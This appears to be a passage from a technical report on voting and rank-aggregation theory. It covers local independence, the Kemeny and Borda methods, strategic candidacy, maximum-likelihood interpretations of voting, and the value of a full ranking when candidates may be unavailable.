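- Independence at the bottom: F(P|A∖{l}) is F(P) with l deleted.

If several rankings tie, each of them, once shortened, must be among the rankings that the method chooses for the smaller profile.

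In *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, Lederer gives the example of a hiring committee, which needs independence at the top because its favourite may turn out to be unavailable. Lederer's other example is someone ranking AI models by their results on several tasks, who needs independence at the bottom so that adding a bad model doesn't reorder the good ones. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, is more concerned with manipulation. Independence at the bottom stops people from changing the order by nominating inferior candidates, and independence at the top stops them from changing it by nominating attractive but infeasible ones.

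Together, the two halves of local independence preserve the order of any group of candidates in consecutive places. For example, we can delete candidates from the top and bottom until only the third, fourth and fifth remain, and their order never changes. We can also delete all but two neighbours, so if a method follows the majority when there are only two candidates, each candidate must beat or tie with the next one down. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, so nobody can be ranked directly above them and they must finish first.

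Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* treats this property of neighbours as equivalent to local independence, but it is weaker. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, z beats x, and w beats all three. A method could rank them w, x, y, z, and then y, z, x after w withdraws. Both rankings have the property, since each candidate beats the next one, but x has fallen from first to last among the remaining three.

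### Which methods satisfy each half

| Method | Independence at the top | Independence at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated winners (plurality, veto or Borda) | Yes | No |
| Repeated elimination (instant runoff, Coombs or Baldwin) | No | Yes |
| Ranking by score (plurality, veto or Borda) | No | No |

Repeated-winner ranking always satisfies the top half of the condition, because if the winner withdraws, the count starts from what used to be the second step. Repeated elimination satisfies the bottom half for the same reason, since the first candidate it removes is the one ranked last.

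Ranking by repeated plurality winners keeps its order when the winner withdraws, but the order can change when the last-placed candidate does. On the hundred ballots it gives T, C, B, but if B withdraws, C beats T by 60 to 40. Instant runoff has the opposite weakness. It ranks the same ballots T, B, C, and that order holds if C withdraws, but C moves ahead of B if T withdraws.

Under ranking by score, the order of the remaining candidates can also change when the last-placed candidate withdraws, as Condorcet pointed out when he criticized Borda's method. His example, which Young reproduces, has 81 voters and three candidates.

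| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Peter | Paul | Jack |
| 1 | Peter | Jack | Paul |
| 29 | Paul | Peter | Jack |
| 10 | Paul | Jack | Peter |
| 10 | Jack | Peter | Paul |
| 1 | Jack | Paul | Peter |

Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, while Peter has 31 and 39. Paul therefore finishes ahead of Peter under any scoring rule that gives more points for a first place than for a second. Jack finishes last, but if he withdraws, Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40.

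According to Electowiki, Schulze's method also fails local independence. In the four-candidate example from the previous section, it ranks a first and b second, and ties c with d. Although c beats d by 51 to 49, chains of strength 58 through a connect c and d in both directions, which produces the tie. If a withdraws, those chains disappear and c moves ahead of d.

### Young's six candidates

In an example from Young, a hundred voters are considering three serious options, a, b and c, and political strategists add three red herrings, d, e and f. Every serious option beats every red herring. Among the serious options, a beats b by 51 to 49 and c by 54 to 46, and b beats c by 68 to 32.

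The Borda count ranks the six c, a, b, d, e, f. Without the red herrings, it ranks the other three b, a, c, which is the exact reverse of their order before. Since a Borda score is a sum of pairwise votes, we can separate the points that each option wins from its serious rivals from those it wins from the red herrings:

| Option | Points against the other serious options | Points against d, e and f | Total |
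|---|---|---|---|
| a | 51 + 54 = 105 | 58 + 60 + 62 = 180 | 285 |
| b | 49 + 68 = 117 | Fewer than 168 | Fewer than 285 |
| c | 46 + 32 = 78 | More than 207 | More than 285 |

Option c loses to both a and b, and finishes first only because it beats the red herrings by larger margins than they do.

The Kemeny ranking is a, b, c, d, f, e, and it keeps a, b, c in that order with or without the red herrings. Any method that follows clear majorities would do equally well here, since a beats everyone, b beats everyone except a, and c beats all the red herrings. The Kemeny ranking also holds up when there are cycles.

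### Why the Kemeny ranking satisfies both halves

Recall that the Kemeny ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Take any group of candidates, I, who occupy consecutive places in it, and split the ranking's total agreement into two parts:

total agreement = agreement on pairs inside I + agreement on all other pairs.

Reordering the members of I within their block doesn't affect the second part, because everyone outside the block is still above all of them or below all of them. If another order of I agreed with more votes, we could use it inside the full ranking and raise the total, but the total is already as large as possible. The members of I are therefore in a Kemeny order for I alone. Taking I to be everyone except the first candidate proves independence at the top, and taking it to be everyone except the last proves independence at the bottom.

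### The Young–Levenglick theorem

Local independence is also one of the conditions that single out the Kemeny ranking. In the version that Young derives from his work with Levenglick, the theorem states that Kemeny's is the only ranking method that satisfies all of the following:

- anonymity and neutrality, which treat voters alike and candidates alike
- unanimity, which is Arrow's Pareto principle
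- reinforcement: if two separate groups of voters have at least one chosen ranking in common, the combined group chooses exactly the rankings they have in common
- local independence

Suppose the House of Representatives and the Senate separately arrive at the same ranking of three proposals, a, b and c. Reinforcement requires that they also arrive at it when they vote together. Kemeny's rule satisfies this because a ranking's agreement with all the voters is the sum of its agreement with each house. A ranking with the highest possible agreement in both houses therefore has the highest in the two combined, and any ranking with less than the highest in either house has less overall.

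With two candidates, majority vote is the only method that meets the conditions. Suppose more voters prefer x to y than y to x. We can split the voters into a balanced group, which must tie the two candidates, and a group that unanimously prefers x. The only ranking the two groups have in common puts x first, so by reinforcement x wins. Local independence extends this to larger elections, where each candidate must beat or tie the one ranked directly below in a majority vote. If the majorities form a ranking without ties, no other order satisfies this requirement, so the method must return that ranking.

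Methods can still differ when there is a cycle. Ranked pairs satisfies local independence but often breaks a cycle differently from Kemeny, so by the theorem it must violate another condition, and it violates reinforcement. Both methods protect equally well against withdrawals from the top or bottom of the ranking, so the case for Kemeny over ranked pairs depends on how much one values reinforcement.

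The repeated methods violate reinforcement too, contrary to the conference version of *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*. Lederer's proof uses ties. Suppose one group ties the rankings xyz and yxz, and another ties xyz and yzx. Reinforcement requires the combined group to choose only xyz, the only ranking both groups chose. But under a repeated-winner method, x and y have equal scores in each group, so they still tie for first when the groups combine, and the method must also choose some ranking with y on top. The failure is minor, because if either group chooses a single ranking and the other group's chosen rankings include it, the combined group chooses exactly that ranking.

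Lederer characterises two of the plurality methods using this weaker form of reinforcement, anonymity, neutrality and a continuity condition. Instant runoff is the only method that satisfies these four conditions, independence at the bottom and a rule protecting minorities. Under that rule, if there are m candidates, anyone whom more than 1/m of the voters rank first must not finish last. Repeatedly choosing the plurality winner is the only method that satisfies the same four conditions, independence at the top and two others. When there is only one voter, the result must match that voter's ballot, and the first few places must not change when a voter swaps two candidates whom they rank below everyone in those places.

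### When someone leaves from the middle

Local independence does not guarantee that the order holds when a candidate withdraws from the middle of the ranking. In the earlier four-candidate example, the Kemeny ranking is b, c, d, a. If c withdraws, the remaining majorities form a cycle: a beats b by 60 to 40, b beats d by 59 to 41, and d beats a by 58 to 42. Kemeny overrides the smallest majority, d's over a, and ranks the candidates a, b, d. The withdrawal of c, who was second, therefore moves a from last place to first.

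Without c, the order a, b, d agrees with 161 pairwise votes and b, d, a agrees with 157. When c runs, inserting c between b and d in the second order adds 168 votes, for a total of 325, while inserting c anywhere in the first order adds at most 152, for a total of no more than 313. The earlier proof doesn't apply because b, d and a aren't in consecutive places, so reordering them also changes which of them rank above c.

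Ranked pairs has the opposite problem on the same profile. It ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, but if b withdraws, the ranking becomes c, d, a, and a drops from first to last.

A panel that offers a job to each candidate in turn removes only the top name after each refusal, so independence at the top is enough. But if c takes another job while b is still considering the offer, the panel should recount before deciding whom to approach next.

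### How badly can scoring rules behave?

Under a scoring rule, the order of the remaining candidates can change even when the candidate who withdraws was ranked first or last. According to Kamwa and Merlin's *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives* (2015), Peter Fishburn's *Inverted orders for monotone scoring rules* (1981) shows that whichever candidate we choose to remove, there is a profile in which removing them reverses the order of all the others.

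Kamwa and Merlin construct a profile of 102 voters that defeats every scoring rule at once. With four candidates, let a first place earn 1 point, a second place w₂, a third place w₃ and a last place nothing, with w₂ at least as large as w₃. The scores are:

- a: 27 + 27w₂ + 24w₃
- d: 26 + 27w₂ + 24w₃
- c: 25 + 24w₂ + 27w₃
- b: 24 + 24w₂ + 27w₃

The ranking is a, d, c, b, whatever the values of w₂ and w₃. If b, who is last, withdraws, three candidates remain, and a second place among them earns w points. Then c has 43 + 30w, d has 32 + 39w and a has 27 + 33w, so their order reverses to c, d, a for every w between 0 and 1. If a withdraws instead, the new ranking is b, d, c, so b moves from last place to first.

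The mathematician Donald Saari showed how general the problem is. Four candidates form 11 subsets with at least two members, and each subset can have its own scoring rule. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Voting paradoxes* explains, for almost all choices of these rules, any combination of rankings, one for each subset, can come from a single profile. The same holds for any larger number of candidates.

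The Borda count is an exception. Its rankings of different subsets all depend on the same pairwise votes, so they can't be completely unrelated. For instance, a candidate who loses to every rival never finishes first, as the previous section explained. In Borda's example from 1770, five voters rank the candidates A, C, B, four rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, B, A. Plurality ranks them A, B, C, but whichever candidate leaves, the other two change places. The Borda count is the only scoring rule for three candidates that rules out this reversal. Any combination of rankings that can occur under the Borda count can also occur under every other scoring rule. With six candidates, plurality allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many combinations as Borda does.

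Counting possible combinations doesn't show how often they occur. Kamwa and Merlin calculated this for four candidates and a very large electorate in which all rankings are equally likely:

| Who withdraws | Result after a recount | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The runner-up wins | 83% | 69% |
| Second | The winner still wins | 97% | 87% |
| Third | The winner still wins | 87% | 75% |
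| Fourth | The winner still wins | 86% | 72% |

The winner is safest when the second-placed candidate withdraws, since that removes the closest rival. Real voters usually agree more than these random ones do, which should make Borda rankings more stable. More agreement may not help plurality, which ordered the lower places badly in the earlier simulations when voters agreed.

### Withdrawing on purpose

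So far, candidates have withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the count. But a candidate who can't win may still care who wins. On the hundred ballots, B spoils the election for C under both plurality and instant runoff. If B prefers C to T, as B's supporters do, B should withdraw so that C wins.

Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton studied this problem, called strategic candidacy, in 2001. In their model, each candidate has preferences about who wins and decides whether to run, and everyone knows who would win from each possible set of candidates. A method is candidacy-strategyproof if no candidate can gain by withdrawing when all the others run. Their theorem, as stated in *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013), is that every candidacy-strategyproof method that respects unanimity is a dictatorship.

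Condorcet's cycle with three voters shows that a withdrawal can change the winner under any method that follows the majority between two candidates. Whoever wins would lose to one of the others by two votes to one. If the third candidate withdraws, that rival wins, so the third candidate gains by leaving if they prefer the rival to the original winner.

Local independence limits which candidates can change the winner by withdrawing. Under Kemeny and instant runoff, the last-placed candidate can't, though someone in the middle may be able to. Under a scoring rule, even the last-placed candidate can. In Kamwa and Merlin's profile, b finishes last under every scoring rule and can make c win instead of a by withdrawing. The 24 voters who rank b first all prefer c to a, so they would be pleased with the change.

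Such withdrawals can improve the result. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) describes a study of single-peaked preferences and methods that always elect a candidate with a majority of first places. If voters are honest and the candidates reach a strong equilibrium, in which no group of them can gain by changing their decisions together, the Condorcet winner is elected. The hundred ballots are single-peaked, and B's withdrawal leads to the Condorcet winner's election.

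But the candidates may never settle on which of them will run. Dutta and colleagues found a method for choosing among four candidates through a sequence of votes in which, for some preferences, no set of candidates is stable. Whoever is running, at least one candidate would gain by entering or leaving. Later models add either a small cost of running, which encourages candidates who can't affect the result to leave, or a benefit from publicity, which encourages them to stay.

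## Is the top of the most probable ranking the candidate most likely to be best?

The top of the most probable ranking is not always the candidate most likely to be best. So far, this report has treated rankings as summaries of what voters want, but Condorcet also treated votes as evidence about which candidates really are better. On that view, a group may have good reason to use one method to rank the candidates and another to pick a winner. According to Truchon's *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation* (2006), Condorcet himself distinguished the most likely ranking from the candidate most likely to be best.

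### Votes as evidence

Condorcet wanted to justify majority rule. *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes* (Truchon and Gordon, 2007) traces his argument to Rousseau, who held that people who lose a vote on a law were mistaken about the general will. Condorcet turned this into a problem in probability.

In his model, the candidates have a true order, which nobody can observe directly. Each voter compares every pair of candidates and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. Errors are independent across pairs and voters. If a voter's comparisons contain a cycle, the voter discards them all and starts again.

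Suppose the true order is R, and a ballot disagrees with it on Δ of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability of that ballot is proportional to

p^(m(m − 1)/2 − Δ) × (1 − p)^Δ,

and therefore to φ^Δ, where φ = (1 − p)/p. This is the Mallows model from the earlier simulations. The constant of proportionality is the same for every true order, because renaming the candidates turns one order into another without changing any distances. Voters are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities:

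Pr(profile | R) is proportional to φ^D(R),

where D(R) is the total swap distance from R to all the ballots. Since φ is less than 1, the profile is most probable when D(R) is as small as possible, which makes R the Kemeny ranking. The exact value of p makes no difference. If every order was equally probable before the vote, Bayes' theorem implies that the Kemeny ranking is also the most probable order after it.

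Condorcet solved the problem only for two and three candidates. Peyton Young gave the general solution two centuries later, in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988).

### Sixty voters

Young also works through an example of Condorcet's with 60 voters and three candidates:

- b beats a by 37 to 23
- c beats a by 31 to 29
- c beats b by 31 to 29

The six possible rankings agree with these numbers of pairwise votes:

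| Ranking | Agreement |
|---|---|
| c, b, a | 31 + 31 + 37 = 99 |
| b, c, a | 29 + 37 + 31 = 97 |
| b, a, c | 37 + 29 + 29 = 95 |
| c, a, b | 31 + 31 + 23 = 85 |
| a, c, b | 29 + 23 + 31 = 83 |
| a, b, c | 23 + 29 + 29 = 81 |

The most probable ranking is c, b, a. But to find the probability that a candidate is the best, we have to add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put that candidate first. Let λ = p/(1 − p) be the odds that a voter gets a pair right. Each extra vote of agreement multiplies a ranking's probability by λ, so

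- Pr(c is best) is proportional to λ⁹⁹ + λ⁸⁵
- Pr(b is best) is proportional to λ⁹⁷ + λ⁹⁵
- Pr(a is best) is proportional to λ⁸³ + λ⁸¹

The two rankings with c on top are the first and fourth most probable, and the two with b on top are the second and third. If voters are accurate, λ is large and the most probable ranking outweighs the others, so c is most likely to be best. If voters are barely better than a coin toss, all six rankings have similar probabilities, and b is most likely to be best because its two rankings together are more probable than c's two.

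| p | c, b, a is the true order | c is best | b is best | a is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 23% | 36% | 41% | 23% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 61% | 61% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 99% | 1% | Almost 0% |

The change comes at p ≈ 0.556. Below that, b is the candidate most likely to be best, and above it c is.

The votes also contain some evidence about p. People who were right 90% of the time would hardly ever split 31 to 29. Even if c, b, a is the true order, the value of p that makes these votes most probable is only about 0.54, so b seems the better choice.

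A larger electorate would change this. If 600 voters voted in the same proportions, the best estimate of p would still be about 0.54, but b would be the candidate most likely to be best only for p below about 0.506. More votes make the most probable ranking more probable relative to the others, which makes its top candidate more likely to be best.

### Why b is the Borda winner

The Borda scores in the example are 66 for b, 62 for c and 52 for a. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, prove that the Borda count always finds the candidate most likely to be best when p is close enough to one half. (If several candidates tie on Borda scores, they may not all be equally likely.)

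To see why, write φ = 1 − ε, where ε is very small. Then φ^D is approximately 1 − εD. For any candidate x, there are (m − 1)! rankings with x on top, and the sum of their probabilities is proportional to roughly

(m − 1)! − ε × (the sum of D(R) over those rankings).

So x is most likely to be best when this sum of distances is smallest. All of these rankings put x above every rival, so each D(R) includes every vote for a rival over x. Any two other candidates appear in one order in half of the rankings and in the opposite order in the other half, so they add the same amount whoever x is. The sum is therefore smallest for the Borda winner, the candidate with the fewest pairwise votes against them.

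The proof guarantees this only if ε is less than 2^(−nm(m − 1)/2). For 60 voters and three candidates the limit is 2⁻¹⁸⁰, which a real electorate could meet only if its voters chose at random. But this limit is much stricter than necessary in the example, where the Borda winner is the right choice up to p = 0.556. In simulations with ten candidates, ten voters and p = 0.55, Procaccia and colleagues found that the Borda count was much better than Kemeny, plurality and several other methods at finding the best candidate, and almost as good as the theoretical optimum. It also did well with 20 candidates, 100 voters and p = 0.505. At p = 0.6 its lead was smaller, because most methods then find the best candidate with only ten voters.

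The same limit gives a series of methods that connects Borda to Kemeny. Suppose we want the best guess at the first k places, in order. When p is close to one half, we should choose the list of k candidates that maximises

the sum of their Borda scores − the number of votes that contradict the order of the list.

For k = 1 this is the Borda count, and for k = m it is Kemeny's rule. With the 60 voters, b has the highest score for first place alone. For the first two places, the order c, b scores 62 + 66 − 29 = 99, while b, c scores 66 + 62 − 31 = 97. So someone naming only the best candidate should choose b, but someone naming the top two in order should answer "c, then b". These answers are consistent because "b" is right whenever b is best, while "c, then b" is right only if the true order is c, b, a.

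### A flaw in Young's argument

Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, point out that Young's analysis of very accurate and very inaccurate voters appears to be flawed. He meant the truth to be a ranking, but his calculations allow it to contain cycles. In effect, they assume that each pair of candidates has its own true winner, independently of the other pairs, and that a candidate is best if they truly beat everyone else. The probability that x is best is then proportional to the product, over all rivals y, of

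1/(1 + φ^(N(x, y) − N(y, x))),

where N(x, y) is the number of voters who rank x above y.

With three candidates, this doesn't affect the comparison of b with c. If c truly beats both a and b, the order of a and b can't create a cycle, so we add up the same two cases as before and get the same answer for the 60 voters.

With four or more candidates, the rivals of the best candidate can form a cycle among themselves. Whether the model allows such cycles matters little when p is close to one half, because both versions then choose a Borda winner. When p is close to 1, the version in which the truth is a ranking chooses a candidate at the top of a Kemeny ranking, while the version that allows cycles follows a rule proposed by Nicolaus Tideman, which picks the candidate whose defeats have the smallest total margin.

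The two rules disagree about the earlier four-candidate example, where the Kemeny ranking is b, c, d, a. Candidate b loses only to a, by 20 votes, and c loses only to b, by 18. The losing margins of a and d total 32 and 20, so Tideman's rule picks c. But even if c is the best, the majorities among a, b and d form a cycle. Anyone who assumes the truth is a ranking must count at least one of those majorities as a further mistake, which is why b comes out ahead in the original model.

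The true comparisons between candidates can form a cycle when several qualities matter. One design can be better than a second on most qualities, the second better than a third on most, and the third better than the first on most. The cyclic model makes it easy to compute which candidate is most likely to be best, which is NP-hard when the truth must be a ranking.

In practice nobody knows p, so Elkind and Shah propose listing every candidate who is most likely to be best for some value of p. For the 60 voters, the list contains b and c. In simulations with five or seven candidates and as many voters, the list contained only one candidate more than 80% of the time.

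### Which methods estimate the truth?

Condorcet started with a theory of voters' errors and looked for the best voting method. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) reverse this approach in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, first presented in 2005, by starting with a method and looking for a theory of errors that would justify it. A method qualifies if, under some such theory, the ballots are most probable when the method's result is the correct one. The theory has to treat voters as independent and equally reliable. Without independence, every method would qualify, because we could simply assume that voters never produce a profile on which the method gets the answer wrong.

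| Method | Can estimate the true winner | Can estimate the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, veto and other scoring rules | Yes | Yes |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes |
| A Borda winner, with the others ranked by Copeland | Yes | No |
| Copeland, ranked pairs, maximin, Bucklin | No | No |

(Maximin ranks candidates by their worst pairwise result. Bucklin counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on, and ranks candidates by how soon they reach a majority.)

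A voting method does not always choose the result that makes the ballots most probable if two groups of voters can produce the same result separately but a different one when their ballots are combined. If a result makes each group's ballots as probable as possible, it also maximises the product of the two probabilities, which is the probability of all the ballots together.

Instant runoff fails as a way of estimating the winner. Suppose three voters rank c, a, b; four rank a, b, c; and six rank b, a, c. Candidate c is eliminated first, and a beats b by seven to six. A second group of 13 votes the same way with b and c exchanged, so a wins there too. But when the two groups are counted together, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a is eliminated first. The example doesn't show that instant runoff fails as a way of estimating the ranking, because the first group produces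 the ranking a, b, c and the second produces a, c, b.

Scoring rules pass both tests. For the winner, suppose the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points it gives the truly best candidate. The probability of a whole profile is then proportional to 2 raised to that candidate's total score, so the candidate with the highest score is the best estimate.

Passing the test is only a modest achievement, since the theory of errors can be implausible. The theory that justifies plurality assumes that each ballot with the best candidate first is twice as probable as each other ballot. This implies that a voter who does not put the best candidate first is as likely to put them last as second, which is true of few real voters.

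A better theory supports the Borda count. It is easier to tell a very good skater from a very bad one than from one who is nearly as good, so p, the probability of ranking a pair correctly, should increase with the distance between the candidates in the true order. Suppose the odds of ranking a pair correctly are e^(αk) for candidates k places apart. If the odds are two to one for neighbours (a probability of 2/3), they are four to one for candidates two places apart (a probability of 4/5). Truchon proves that under this assumption the most probable ranking is the Borda ranking.

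This is because each correct vote now counts in proportion to the distance between the two candidates in the ranking. Swapping two neighbours in a proposed ranking changes the weighted total by exactly the difference between their Borda scores, so the most probable ranking must list the candidates in descending order of Borda score. For the 60 voters, b, c, a has a weighted total of 29 + 31 + 2 × 37 = 134, and c, b, a has 31 + 37 + 2 × 31 = 130. Candidate b is now at the top of the most probable ranking too. Part of the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet therefore depends on a factual question about how people make mistakes.

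### How many votes does it take?

In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) again use the model with a single p, this time to study how many ballots a method needs to recover the whole true order with high probability. Kemeny's rule, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest. Ranked pairs, Copeland and Schulze also do well, because they too return the majority ranking whenever the majorities form one. For all these methods, the number of ballots needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and no method can improve on that rate.

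The argument looks at one pair at a time. If x is truly better than y, x leads y by at least (2p − 1)n votes on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability that x fails to win a majority over y is at most e^(−n(2p − 1)²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any majority is wrong is at most

(m(m − 1)/2) × e^(−n(2p − 1)²/2).

With p = 0.6 and ten candidates, 341 ballots bring this below 5%. With 100 candidates, 576 are enough.

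Plurality is far worse than the Borda count at recovering the full order. A candidate's chance of coming first on a ballot is multiplied by φ for each step down the true order. With p = 0.6, it falls by a third at each step, so the last two of 100 candidates almost never get a first place, and their plurality scores can't show which of them is better. Caragiannis and colleagues prove a lower bound which implies that plurality would need more than 10¹⁶ ballots to have a 95% chance of getting the full order right. The Borda count uses every place on the ballot, and the number of ballots it needs grows at most slightly faster than the square of the number of candidates.

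Plurality has no such trouble if the group only wants a winner. With p = 0.6, the best candidate can expect at least a third of the first places, and the second-best only two thirds as many. With 300 ballots, plurality therefore has more than a 95% chance of electing the best candidate, whether there are ten candidates or 100. Caragiannis and colleagues also cite a study by Chierichetti and Kleinberg (2012) in which voters receive imperfect signals about which single alternative is correct. Its results suggest that plurality is close to the best possible method for that task.

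### Judging figure skaters

Figure skating is one of the more plausible settings for a true order, because the International Skating Union (ISU) tells judges how many points to subtract for each type of mistake. Until the 2006 Winter Olympics, each judge's marks served only to rank the skaters, and the ISU then combined the rankings. Until 1998, it did this mainly by comparing skaters' median ranks. It then switched to counting how many other skaters each one beat or tied by majority, with Borda scores to break ties.

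Truchon and Gordon simulated both rules along with Borda and Kemeny. In their model, as in Truchon's, judges may find it easier to compare skaters who are further apart in the true order. The results below, for nine judges and six skaters, count the pairs that each method puts in the wrong order. The methods come in the same order if errors near the top count for more.

| Chance of a correct comparison for skaters one, two and three places apart | Methods, from fewest errors to most |
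|---|---|
| 75%, 88%, 95% | Borda, 1994 rule, 1998 rule, Kemeny |
| 73%, 79%, 83% | 1998 rule, Kemeny, 1994 rule, Borda |
| 75%, 75%, 75% | 1998 rule, Kemeny, 1994 rule, Borda |

(The "1994 rule" is the one the ISU replaced in 1998.) Borda can come first or last, depending on how quickly comparisons get easier as candidates get further apart. The 1998 rule and Kemeny differ very little because both follow the majority preferences whenever those form a ranking. When the simulated judges were more accurate about candidates who were further apart, a maximum likelihood rule that used their exact error rates generally did best, but the ISU couldn't have known those rates.

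Truchon and Gordon chose error rates that seemed plausible for skating rather than estimating them from real competitions, so the simulations can't show which method the ISU should have used. They do show how much the methods' accuracy depends on the judges' accuracy. When each comparison had a 60% chance of being right, every method got the order of just three skaters wrong more than half the time. At 90%, the methods were wrong less than 1% of the time in almost every case.

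Real judges surely don't form their rankings by comparing every pair separately and starting again after a cycle. With nine skaters and a constant 75% chance of a correct comparison, the simulation generated about half a billion sets of comparisons to obtain 36,000 panels of nine judges. It discarded more than 99.9% of the sets because they contained cycles. Real judges also aren't always independent. In a companion paper, Gordon and Truchon allow for judges who favour skaters of their own nationality.

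### Elections without a true order

An objection to this is that many elections have no true order to find. Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish two views of voting. In the first, votes are estimates of how good the candidates are. In the second, people's preferences simply differ, and voting is meant to find a good compromise.

The first view fits the online game EteRNA, which Procaccia and colleagues use as their main example. Players vote on designs for RNA molecules, and a laboratory makes the chosen designs and tests whether they fold properly. The view is much less convincing for an election between political camps. On the hundred ballots for T, C and B, Condorcet's model makes C, T, B the most probable true order. If that were the true order, it should also be the most common ballot, but only 13 voters submitted it. The rankings T, C, B and C, B, T are each one swap away from it and should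 be about equally common, but 40 voters submitted T, C, B and only 13 submitted C, B, T. Random mistakes about a single order would rarely produce so large a difference.

Young replies that the Kemeny ranking doesn't need a true order, because it also follows from the axioms discussed in the previous section. Truchon and Gordon add that he also saw it as a way of reaching a compromise between conflicting opinions. This is a good defence of the Kemeny ranking, but it doesn't support the argument that b should win among the 60 voters. That argument depends on the probabilities that b and c are really the best, and without a true order there are no such probabilities. A group that adopts Kemeny's rule for its axioms alone has no reason to reject c, who is first in the ranking and beats both of the others. Anyone who still prefers b needs a different argument, such as Maskin's case for the Borda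 count.

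## How much is the rest of the ranking worth if the winner may be unavailable?

A full ranking can be useful to a group even if the group doesn't believe the candidates have a true order. Maskin reports that Arrow saw the ranking as a contingency plan in case the first choice is unavailable. In his 1950 paper, Arrow compares a community to a consumer whose tastes stay fixed while prices and income change. The community ranks the alternatives once, and on each occasion chooses the highest-ranked one available.

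In Arrow's example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, he wants officials to cross the dead candidate's name off every ballot and rerun the procedure on the remaining names, instead of using the original ranking. He hoped for a method under which the ranking and the recount always agree, but no reasonable method keeps its order whoever withdraws. A group therefore has to choose between the two, and the ranking is worth having only if it is a good substitute for the recount or if a recount is impossible.

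### More information, but how much more value?

One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, yes or no. If all rankings of five candidates are equally likely, the winner's name gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits and the full ranking gives log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. Second place accounts for 2 of the extra bits, third place for 1.6 and fourth place for 1.

The information in the rest of the ranking matters only if it changes a decision. If each candidate is independently unavailable with probability 0.2, the group has to look at second place 20% of the time, third place 4% and fourth place 0.8%.

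Suppose there are three candidates, worth 1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the group, and an empty post is worth nothing. With the same 0.2 chance of losing each of them, a group that follows the correct ranking gets on average

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2² × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.931.

A group that knows only the winner, and otherwise picks at random among those available, gets 0.886. The two groups act differently only when the winner is gone and both of the others are available, which happens 12.8% of the time. The ranking then gives 0.8, while a random pick gives 0.45 on average. If p is the probability that a candidate is unavailable, and v₂ and v₃ are the values of the second and third candidates, the gap is

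p(1 − p)² × (v₂ − v₃)/2.

| Chance that each candidate is unavailable | Gap if the third is worth 0.1 | Gap if the third is worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| 33% | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| 80% | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The winner's value does not affect the gap. The gap is largest when p is one third, because at lower values the group rarely needs a replacement, and at higher values it rarely has two replacements to choose from. In practice, the winner may be the candidate most likely to have other offers. If the winner is unavailable half the time and the others a fifth of the time, the gap in the first case rises from 0.045 to 0.112.

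The group might also be able to vote again. If a new vote costs c and reliably finds the better of the two remaining candidates, the group will hold one whenever c is less than (v₂ − v₃)/2. The ranking then saves only p(1 − p)² × c on average, which is nothing if voting again is free.

All this assumes that the list has the losers in the right order. If it does so only with probability q, the gap becomes p(1 − p)² × (v₂ − v₃) × (q − ½). When q is below one half, the gap is negative and the list is worse than no list. On the hundred ballots for T, C and B, for example, plurality's runner-up is B, whom only 34 voters prefer to C. If T leaves, following the list would give 34 voters the one they prefer of B and C, compared with an average of 50 for a coin toss and 66 for picking C.

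### The unavailable candidate model

Lu and Boutilier (2010) complain in *The Unavailable Candidate Model* that people who compute rankings rarely explain what the ranking is for. They propose using it to choose a winner when it is uncertain which candidates will be available. A policy names a winner for every possible set S of available candidates. One kind of policy is to follow a ranking and always pick the highest-ranked member of S.

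A voter counts as dissatisfied if the group picks anyone other than that voter's favourite among the available candidates. The best policy minimises the expected number of dissatisfied voters. If nothing restricts the choice of policy, the best is to recount the first places among the available candidates and elect the plurality winner. A ranking can't always match this. If three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, the ranking a, b, c is as good as any. But if the group follows it when b is unavailable, it elects a, although two of the three voters prefer c.

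Lu and Boutilier defend rankings as convenient. A table of winners for ten candidates would need 1,013 entries, one for each set of two or more candidates, while a ranking is a list of ten names that anyone can follow without seeing the ballots.

To find the best ranking, suppose again that each candidate is independently unavailable with probability p. For a ranking r, a candidate c and a voter v, let

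- j be the number of candidates whom r puts above c
- k be the number of candidates whom v prefers to c but r puts below c.

The group picks c if c is available and the j candidates above c are not, which has probability (1 − p)pʲ. In that case v is satisfied only if the k candidates are all unavailable too. The expected number of dissatisfied voters is therefore the sum, over all voters and candidates, of

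(1 − p) × pʲ × (1 − pᵏ).

The factor pʲ makes the top of the ranking far more important than the bottom. Places after the third matter only when the first three candidates are all unavailable, so they add at most p³n dissatisfied voters. With p = 0.2, that is at most 0.8% of the electorate, no matter how long the ranking is.

Here is how several policies do on the hundred ballots when p = 0.2:

| Policy | Average number of dissatisfied voters |
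|---|---|
| Recount first places among those available | 46.2 |
| Follow T, C, B | 48.8 |
| Take T, or pick at random if T is gone | 50.8 |
| Follow T, B, C | 52.9 |
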